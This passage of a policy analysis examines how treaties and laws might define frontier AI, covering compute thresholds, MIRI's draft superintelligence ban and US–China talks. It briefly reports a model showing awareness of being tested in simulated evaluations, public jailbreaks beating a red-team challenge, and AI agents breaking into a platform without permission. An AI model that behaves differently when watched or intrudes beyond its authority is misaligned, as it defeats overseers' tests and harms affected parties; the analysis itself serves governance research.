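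A law could borrow this rule by applying its duties when a developer cannot show that its model is below the threshold. This would give developers a reason to build better tests. But as tests saturate, developers may be unable to show that any new model is below the threshold, which would then no longer distinguish between new models.

Developers are also trying to improve the tests. OpenAI has introduced three biological tests based on unpublished experiments, so that the model cannot have seen the answers, and runs some tests on a version trained not to refuse. It also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff with simulated tools to make the setting more realistic. When another model was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being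 tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records.

Government institutes can test models without a commercial interest in the result. Britain's institute based its hacking exercises on recent attacks by AI models on real software projects, and is running further experiments on whether Astra behaves differently when it suspects it is in a simulation. But outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for access and time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and the British institute also said its time was limited in another part of its work. Governments have a clearer advantage in studying nuclear weapons risk, since OpenAI says nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting.

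### Ability and intent

A capability threshold applies to a model because of what it could do in anyone's hands, even if its developer has only good intentions. This differs from the general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which depends on what somebody intends to do with a substance.

A purpose test would be hard to apply to the developer of a general system. The company can truthfully say that it built the model for medicine, programming and other peaceful uses. Any dangerous purpose belongs to a user the company may never have met. The treaties' conditions on type and quantity do not help much either, because the same model could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

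It is also difficult to judge users' intentions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The company therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which restricted possible attackers but also students, doctors and scientists.

Purpose becomes useful again when a company decides whom to trust. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, and its policy allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory can show who it is and what it works on, which is better evidence of intent than the wording of a single question. A purpose test could also apply to a developer that trained a specialised model to design weapons, because its choice of training data and tests would help reveal its aim.

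## Treaty proposals and United States–China talks on superintelligence

Several groups of researchers want governments to agree by treaty not to build superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe. Their drafts have to identify something that does not exist yet, as the Soviet proposal on new weapons of mass destruction did. The United States and China have begun talks, but only one government's account of them uses the word "superintelligence".

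### A ban enforced by numbers

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Article I forbids governments from developing superintelligence "by any means" or permitting activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

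No inspector could apply that definition to a model, so the draft presumes that any developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission from the coalition's technical body is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser has to prove how much computation the developer used, but not what the model could do. Unlike the EU's AI Act, MIRI's definitions article does not let the developer contest the presumption.

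The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs do not. For example, a company training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10²² FLOP. It would have to show the technical body its code and data, and could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, had each approved the run in writing.

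People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers could train those models further, using at most 10²³ FLOP.

A project that stays below the limits can still violate Article I. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a general ban with schedules of chemicals for inspectors. But the draft exempts small runs from oversight, so a laboratory that found a way to build superintelligence using little compute could violate Article I without being monitored.

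The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because they would soon make a fixed limit too generous. Any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Unlike a list of banned methods, an approved list automatically excludes new methods, but this means harmless improvements must also wait for approval.

### The chip rules

Inspectors cannot check the limits on training unless they know where the computers are. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these chips. A university could keep two eight-H100 servers in its own building, but a third would put it over the limit.

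The authors concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the rule depends mainly on how many operations a group of chips can perform each second. The limit of 16 fits the limits on training fairly well. Running constantly at full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years.

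The 16-chip limit is still a convention. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that it is twice the limit the book called clearly safe. Detection is the greater weakness. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. Such a cluster fits in a cupboard, so it would be harder to find than a secret nuclear programme, which needs reactors or large numbers of centrifuges.

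### "Nobody knows"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges that its numbers have little support. Asking how high a limit would be too high, it answers, "Unfortunately, nobody knows." Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher either, and MIRI calls its own limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough. Developers can forecast how a larger model will score on a statistical measure of its predictions, but they cannot tell from that score which particular abilities it will have. The forecasts also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right response is to brake hard.

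The analogy supports caution but not the choice of 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵. It also assumes that the cliff exists, and a government that doubts this will see only what it would lose by stopping. The right number also depends on the limit's purpose. The institute observes that someone worried about unemployment might want a limit low enough to stop any model from surpassing today's best, while its own aim is only to prevent unacceptably dangerous models. It still recommends staying below the current frontier because it cannot tell how far beyond the frontier the danger lies.

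If the number is a guess, the procedure for changing it matters. The director-general of the technical body could change the limits immediately where delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto. The vetoes make the limits hard to loosen, presumably by design, but equally hard to tighten. If a new method made 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous, the country that benefited most from it could veto a lower limit, and any emergency reduction would lapse after thirty days.

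### Banning an outcome or its precursors

A ban on "AI that could cause extinction" has a legal problem if it gives courts no other criterion to apply. Conclusive proof that a system could destroy humanity would come only after it had done so, too late for any court to act. Until then, a court would have to rely on forecasts, on which experts disagree widely. Most legal systems also require criminal laws to make clear in advance what is forbidden. A developer accused under such a ban could truthfully answer that nobody had shown its model to be capable of causing extinction.

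The objection does not rule out all laws against future harm. Governments punish people for attempted murder, or for possessing explosives without a licence, before anyone is hurt. They can do so because a court can recognise the forbidden step. MIRI's draft uses computation as that step. The main alternative is to prohibit precursor capabilities, meaning those a system would probably need before it could cause a catastrophe.

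Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives three examples: AI that can independently copy itself, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks of a given difficulty. Testers can already check for the first by placing a model on an isolated network and watching whether it installs a working copy of itself on another machine. They do not have to predict what the copies would do next.

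The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it would also prefer to limit capabilities directly. But capabilities can be tested only after training, when the institute fears it may be too late to contain a dangerous model. Finke adds that nobody has specified capability levels in a way that would withstand gaming, and that governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to give up.

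Some precursors also already exist. For example, a ban on highly capable autonomous hacking might cover GPT-6 Astra, which customers already use. Governments could easily have accepted that ban in 2023, but now they would have to make a company withdraw a product. A list of precursors would also miss unforeseen dangers, as the list of terrorist acts does.

The two approaches work best at different times. A regulator can use computation to decide which training runs need permission to begin, and could use precursor capabilities to decide when to stop one. MIRI's draft contains a little of both, since the technical body may pause a run if monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities, though the draft does not define "worrisome".

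### Leaving the decision to institutes or to later protocols

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals written since 2023 and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a ten-thousandfold difference, even though the people behind the proposals broadly share the same worry. Some proposals had several tiers. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

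The proposed "conditional AI safety treaty" does not specify a numerical threshold. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold, revise it and perhaps add other measures. Crossing it would not be illegal, because it serves only as an "initial filter". During development, the institutes would examine any model that crossed it, and if they found the risk "unacceptable", the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

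The treaty therefore depends on the meaning of "unacceptable", which the institutes would decide case by case. The recommendations call for institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but require a pause if the institutes determine that it does. They give no clear instruction for an institute that cannot tell either way. This may be the usual situation, since Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

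Institutes in different countries would also have to trust one another. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. China has no single official institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. Allies could probably trust each other's results, but rivals would have good reason to suspect each other of favouring their own companies' models. MIRI's pair of inspectors avoids that problem, but each side might block the other's projects out of spite or for commercial advantage.

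In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas would postpone more of the detail. They favour a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general duties and adds specific ones later through separate agreements called protocols. The ozone treaties are a successful example. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments mainly promised to cooperate and do research, and the Montreal Protocol two years later listed the chemicals they would phase out.

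A loose term does little harm in a convention of this kind, because each protocol can define what it covers. Villalobos and Maas use "advanced AI" to cover both general systems with near-human performance across many tasks and narrow ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The same restrictions would not suit both, but a protocol on reporting large training runs could use a compute threshold, while one on biological design tools could list the tools.

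Governments may agree on the protocols too late, or never. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005. Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that combines a broad scope with firm obligations from the start on matters where states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas also want the convention to list the expected protocols, with timetables. This is good advice, but a timetable cannot make governments agree. India's proposed convention on terrorism has been on a UN agenda for three decades.

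### How the limits would end

A government can obey a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without deciding what superintelligence is, but it will have to decide when somebody proposes raising the limit, because it must then judge whether more powerful AI would be safe. Finke calls the test for raising a limit a "relaxation condition". His survey of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment found none that specified criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

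MIRI's draft suggests several conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its designers intend) and an "established consensus" that the methods work on superintelligence. Both require experts to agree on what a superintelligence would be like. The draft has moved the undefined term from the rules for starting the halt to the rules for ending it. The term may be harder to handle there, because companies will have waited years to resume and will press for a generous reading.

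Finke compares the options for ending the limits by accuracy, ease of verification, respect for sovereignty and precedent. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has no connection to safety. A period without serious AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but it is weak evidence about the safety of models more powerful than those in use, and somebody who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident. Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide but one of the harder ones to verify. One possible test is whether skilled attackers can make a powerful model produce harmful output. In a trial he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on one system and none of them succeeded on all ten tasks. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days.

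He recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government could also withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest recorded time a company has taken to build a very large data centre.

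Postponing the question is sensible, because researchers should know more in five years. But the limits in MIRI's draft stay in place if the United States and China disagree, whereas Finke's expire unless the parties agree to extend them. Under Finke's proposal, a government that wanted to resume development would have little reason to accept any definition of safety, since it could wait for the limits to expire. The expiry also makes the proposal easier to sign.

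### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. In New York, economic officials from the two countries had already discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the end of the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, as well as a communication channel for "SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue was due "by November 2026".

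Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of outcomes, which includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". None of the eight Chinese items mentions such an agreement or uses the term.

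President Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" as a new name for the same technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In this usage, even an ordinary chatbot is superintelligence, whereas MIRI uses the word for a machine that could destroy humanity, which does not exist. If American officials kept the president's vocabulary, they would read a treaty "prohibiting superintelligence" as a ban on all AI.

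Translation could turn this into a real dispute. A Chinese text might translate "SI" as the ordinary Chinese word for AI or as the much narrower term for superhuman AI. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters presume that equally authoritative language versions of a treaty mean the same thing. If the versions cannot be read that way, interpreters adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. This would probably resolve a bad translation, but only if the two governments agreed on the purpose.

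### Shenzhen and the "guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two discussed superintelligence without specifying a definition. China's account stressed keeping AI under human control, a phrase Xi had also used in Washington. That day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

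Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made the most specific claim the next day. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders thought people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Voice of America noted in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

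### Commitments that need no shared term

The dialogue can operate without a common term, since officials can discuss any system that worries either side. The incident channel can too, if the governments agree on which events justify a call. Berkowitz points out that they have not made this clear. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. An AI version could cover, for instance, an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without its developer's permission. Officials would not need to know how much computation was used to train the agent, or whether it was superintelligent.

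A broad trigger is acceptable here because an unnecessary call does little harm. The harder problem is that a government may not want to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a system, and a precise definition would not make it more willing to do so.

The military understanding depends on the meanings of "involved" and "major", and again not much on that of "SI". Bessent's first phrase covers every military decision that AI makes, which could include routing supply lorries. His second covers only major actions and would leave out a drone attack on a single tank. As with autonomous weapons, an officer's hasty approval might count as involvement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was clear which decision that promise covered, although outsiders could not verify it.

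Talk of "guardrails" commits neither government to anything until the guardrails are specified. If the two governments chose to limit training, they could follow MIRI's method and set the limit in FLOP and chips, without having to agree on what to call the technology. But they would then have to let each other's inspectors count those chips. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. The dispute over chips and export controls remains unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive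 action together".

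## Which strategies transfer to frontier AI, and how they could fail

Most of the older regimes combine two or three substitutes for a definition.

| Regime | What replaced the definition | Who decides doubtful cases | How the rule changes | What outsiders can verify | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Treaties on specific acts, national definitions, lists of names | National courts; a Security Council committee for sanctions | New treaties, often after attacks; new listings by consensus | Whether a state has passed laws and frozen assets | Governments use broad laws against opponents |
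| Weapons of mass destruction | A short list and a clause for comparable future weapons | Nobody in particular | The General Assembly reaffirms the 1948 text | Very little | American law stretched the label to pipe bombs and fentanyl |
| Nuclear weapons | Quantities of fissile material | The IAEA's board | Board decisions; suppliers revise export lists | Declared material | Hidden programmes and blocked inspections |
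| Chemical weapons | A test of purpose, with schedules for inspectors | The OPCW's member states | A simplified procedure for the schedules | Declared plants and stocks | Secret weapons, some of them unlisted for decades |
| Biological weapons | A test of purpose with no list | The parties; the Security Council, subject to veto | Shared understandings at review conferences | Almost nothing | A vast secret Soviet programme |
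| Cybercrime | A list of offences | National courts | Guidance notes and protocols | The text of national laws | Slow requests, and countries that shelter criminals |
| Risky biological research (US) | Lists of agents and effects, then a test of expected harm | Researchers, their institutions and funding agencies | New federal policies | Federally funded projects | Lists missed surprises; the broad test halted harmless work |
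| Autonomous weapons | A working characterisation | Nobody yet | Consensus of the parties | Little, because autonomy is in the software | No treaty after thirteen years |

### Would a definition have helped?

Most of the worst failures had causes other than a missing definition. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons and Iraq hid its bomb programme because both knew these were illegal. China kept Masood Azhar off the sanctions list for ten years to protect an ally. A better definition of a nuclear weapon would not let inspectors back into Iran's bombed enrichment plants. The chemical weapons treaty's general ban covered Novichoks before anyone listed them.

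A definition would have made more difference where governments applied a vague term to their own citizens and institutions. If Resolution 1373 had contained even the narrow wording the Security Council recommended three years later, governments would have found it harder to present prosecuting dissidents as a UN obligation. A casualty threshold in the American criminal statute would have excluded most pipe bombs. Clearer criteria might also have spared tuberculosis researchers a pause of more than a year. Definitions seem to be better at protecting people subject to a rule than at exposing governments that cheat.

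The table makes definitions seem less necessary than they are, though, because it includes few agreements that governments never concluded. The Soviet proposal of 1975 failed partly because nobody could say what it would ban, and the drafters of the International Criminal Court's statute left out terrorism partly because they had no acceptable definition of it.

### The conditions that made the substitutes work

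Nuclear safeguards depend on a scarce physical input, and training a leading AI model has a similar bottleneck in advanced chips. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) says that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and that a few factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. But the finished model can run on a few chips, and the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage.

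According to Barnett, a compute threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are safe. Both conditions become harder to meet as training methods improve, and he cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The first condition, scarcity, holds for training today but not for using an already trained model.

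Chemical schedules also rely on the listed items staying the same. Sarin has the same structure in every laboratory, whereas developers keep changing their models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found that the newer one completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. Fine-tuning, one way to change a model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

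The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model, so the provider's duties continue through updates, although old test results may no longer describe the model. Changes by other companies are harder to cover. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than fine-tuning normally needs.

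The hijacking treaties worked because everybody recognised a hijacking. Governments can agree on similarly clear cases for AI if they describe events, such as an AI agent shutting down a foreign hospital's network. The clearest examples of a "frontier model", by contrast, change every few months.

Somebody must also decide new cases quickly. The OPCW's members took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to bring the first Novichok listings into force. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now match closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a committee took as long as the OPCW to restrict a new AI ability, that ability might already have been freely available for some twenty months.

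The EU's AI Office can move faster. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it can't respond to incidents it doesn't know about. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to a European lawmaker's complaint reported in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

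Finally, the older regimes had time to correct mistakes. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme and strengthened its inspections afterwards. Barnett classifies losses of control by how easily governments could undo them. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them, but he considers it almost impossible to reverse the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of a more efficient training method. Missing a dangerous model is therefore much worse if people can download it than if its developer can switch it off.

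Lists of harmful acts transfer best, because they require agreement only on core cases. Counting computation transfers to training as a way to flag models that deserve attention, but a low count does not mean that a model is safe. Purpose tests suit users and developers of specialised weapons software. Designation works within a jurisdiction where companies trust the authority and can appeal its decisions, but it would be much harder between rival states.

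### One distilled model under every strategy

Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model is distilled from a much larger one, whose answers make up some of the training text. It is unremarkable in short tests, but it matches the leading models at cyberattacks when it can process 100 million tokens on one task.

This is plausible. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computation used during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. If an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today, Barnett's range implies that 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough in nine months to about three years.

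But smaller developers have not fully caught up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 on average in one simulated attack, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

| Strategy | Does it cover the distilled model? | When? | Where? |
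|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Never | American state laws |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Only if generating the training data took enough computation | Before or during training | European Union |
| Designation | Yes, if officials discover its ability | After training, probably after release | European Union; perhaps South Korea |
| Capability threshold | Yes, if testers allow enough computation | Usually before release | Wherever the developer has adopted one |
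| Comparison with leading models | Not by general test scores; arguably under the Bletchley wording | After training | Nowhere as a binding rule |
| Rules for public AI services | Only if the service could shape opinion or mobilise people | Before launch | China |
| List of offences | Only attacks that people commit with it | After an attack or attempt | Parties to the Budapest Convention |
| Purpose test | Only a user or developer who intends harm | When evidence of intent appears | Nowhere yet for AI models in general |
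| List of named models | Only once somebody adds it | Probably after harm | Nowhere yet by treaty |
| Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Before training | Nowhere; MIRI's draft only |

The European result depends on some surprising arithmetic. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company need not count the computation that trained the larger model. It must count the computation that the larger model used to write training data, including discarded answers, unless the data are public. If the larger model uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 3 trillion tokens, that adds

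2 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

and brings the total to 5.6 × 10²⁴. If it writes ten answers for every one the company keeps, the addition is 6 × 10²⁴ and the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so the company could still estimate 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith. It could also publish the data and leave that computation out.

The result could differ if the same company made both models, because the Commission might treat the small one as a later stage of the large one. Either way, the distilled model exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, so the company would normally have the AI Act's lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the company could not necessarily avoid these duties by keeping the model in-house.

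Someone would have to test the model properly before the Commission could designate it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded unless testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks the leading models could reliably complete from about two hours of skilled human work to 14. A capability threshold that does not specify the token limit could therefore miss the distilled model.

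Rules on how people use the model could fill the gap, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it surveyed attach duties to computation at the time of use. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of such computation might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor, but the amount in this case would not. Processing 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the computation used to train the model. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could do this in less than a day at 1% of their full speed.

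Cloud companies could watch their customers for signs of attacks. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a technically advanced government that runs the model itself.

Only the proposed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP reliably catches the distilled model before training. It would also stop harmless models of the same size, including ones that cannot hack at all.

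### Failures to expect, and what the repairs would cost

A list of restricted AI models might grow only after harm occurs, as nuclear export lists and terrorism treaties did. The chemical weapons treaty lets governments list an agent that resembles a known one before anyone uses it. An AI body could likewise list a new model because it passes the same hacking tests as one that has caused damage. This would restrict some harmless models. Publishing the tests would also help developers train models to pass or fail them, and could show attackers which models to seek out.

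**Proxies that companies game or progress overtakes.** *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls training computation a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a broader measure:

score = *a* × log(training computation) + *b* × log(computation used to answer)

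The weights *a* and *b* determine how much the computation used for training and for answering each count. If they are equal, a model trained with a twentieth of the computation of another gets the same score when it uses twenty times as much to answer. This would put the distilled model alongside much larger ones. However, the developer controls only the training computation. Anyone who downloads the model can increase the computation used to answer, so the developer could not know in advance which rules applied. Nuclear safeguards suggest a simpler fix: use the number to plan inspections, and never treat a small amount as proof of innocence. That requires enough inspectors to look below the threshold too.

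**Governments could stretch labels for political ends.** A government might designate a competitor's model as dangerous to keep it out of the market, or call a critic's software a weapon. The American experience with fentanyl suggests that each legal power should have its own definition, and Kadi's case suggests that the authority should have to give reasons for a designation and submit it to independent review. The authority would then have to disclose some of its evidence, which might include methods for misusing the model. If the restriction were suspended during a long review, people could copy the model in the meantime.

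The Budapest Convention reduced the divergence between national definitions with a common list of offences, and Resolution 1373 might have done so with a minimum definition. But a government that wants discretion may refuse to join, and negotiators who want every government to join may weaken the minimum until it changes very little.

The governments that banned cluster munitions agreed on a purpose first and settled the exemptions at the end. To avoid stalling over definitions, AI negotiators could likewise agree to prevent AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids before deciding which models to inspect. But the cluster munitions talks succeeded without the United States, Russia and China, and an AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

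### A layered design

A treaty could combine several of these fixes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with lists of chemicals that guide inspections. The AI treaty's first layer would be a broad functional duty, under which governments would promise not to use AI to cause mass casualties or disable essential services, and to stop developers in their territory from releasing models without adequate safeguards against those uses.

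The second layer would be a measurable trigger for reporting and inspection. Developers would report any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and any model that passed a listed test within a stated token limit. The third layer would be a technical body that revised the computation threshold, the tests and their token limits as methods changed.

If the computation trigger were 10²⁵ FLOP, the distilled model would probably fall below it but could still meet the test trigger before release. A developer that skipped the test could not claim that a low FLOP count made the release lawful, because the general duty would still apply. This is the main advantage over the American state laws, which impose no frontier duties on models below their computation threshold.

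The design has two serious weaknesses. The test trigger works only if small developers run expensive tests, so the treaty would need a lower computation threshold for testing, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, and public money to help small developers pay. Governments would also interpret "adequate safeguards" differently until the technical body had decided some cases. The broad duty should therefore bind governments, while penalties for companies should depend on the clearer triggers. Otherwise a developer could be punished under a standard it could not have understood beforehand.

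### Changing the numbers without new ratification

If every government had to ratify each new threshold, the numbers would be out of date before they took effect. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines a "controlled substance" by listing chemicals in its annexes, and Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten limits on those chemicals through "adjustments", which don't need ratification by each government.

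The parties first consider a scientific assessment. The secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting where the parties will vote on it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can decide by a two-thirds majority. That majority must include most of the voting developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and most of the other voting countries, so neither group can outvote the other.

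An adjustment binds all parties to the treaty, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. The parties do not need to ratify each adjustment, because they accepted this procedure when they joined. For example, they adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) announced that these would take effect for all parties on 5 August 1996.

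The parties can use this power only to change the amounts and timetables for listed chemicals, and the values that express how much damage each one does. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that had replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals.

Under an AI treaty with the same division between adjustments and amendments, the parties could lower a training threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to start counting the computation models use to answer questions. Developers keep finding new ways to improve models, so the drafters should include several quantities from the beginning, even if some limits are initially too high to matter.

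American law shows how such a procedure can work domestically and how a legislature can limit it. Congress accepted later changes to the Montreal Protocol in advance by defining the treaty to include adjustments adopted by its parties. In 1997 the parties adjusted the treaty to end most production of the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries by 2005. Congress then told the Environmental Protection Agency to follow the treaty's timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998 and not to impose a stricter one.

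The parties to the Montreal Protocol also make ordinary decisions, such as how much methyl bromide farmers may still use. An environmental group sued the EPA for allegedly violating two of these decisions. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that such decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The court said that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. The ruling did not concern adjustments to the protocol, but it suggests that an AI treaty should state precisely which numbers its technical body may change, and that Congress should explicitly accept that power.

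The Montreal timetable is also too slow for AI. Proposals must be circulated six months before the meeting, and changes take effect six months after the official notice, so the process takes at least a year. The 1995 changes took about fourteen months from the latest date for circulating the proposals. By then, open-weight models might have had the ability in question for most of a year. Emergency reductions under MIRI's draft would be faster, but they would lapse after thirty days without approval from a council in which the United States and China have vetoes. The draft could instead keep an emergency reduction in force until the council voted to lift it. However, a mistaken reduction would then last longer too, and either country could use its veto to preserve one that mainly hurt the other.

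Neither country is likely to accept being outvoted on its most valuable technology. They might accept majority votes on tests and reporting thresholds, where a mistake would mean extra paperwork, while keeping vetoes over bans.

### The danger of mutual accusation

A vague duty between rivals could make relations worse. China might say that an American model able to find software flaws breaches the duty to prevent cyberattacks, and the United States might say the same about a Chinese model. Each would call its own model defensive but would not want to open its laboratories to prove it. Either could cite the other's supposed violation as a reason to abandon the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has had this problem, because research on defences can look much like work on weapons.

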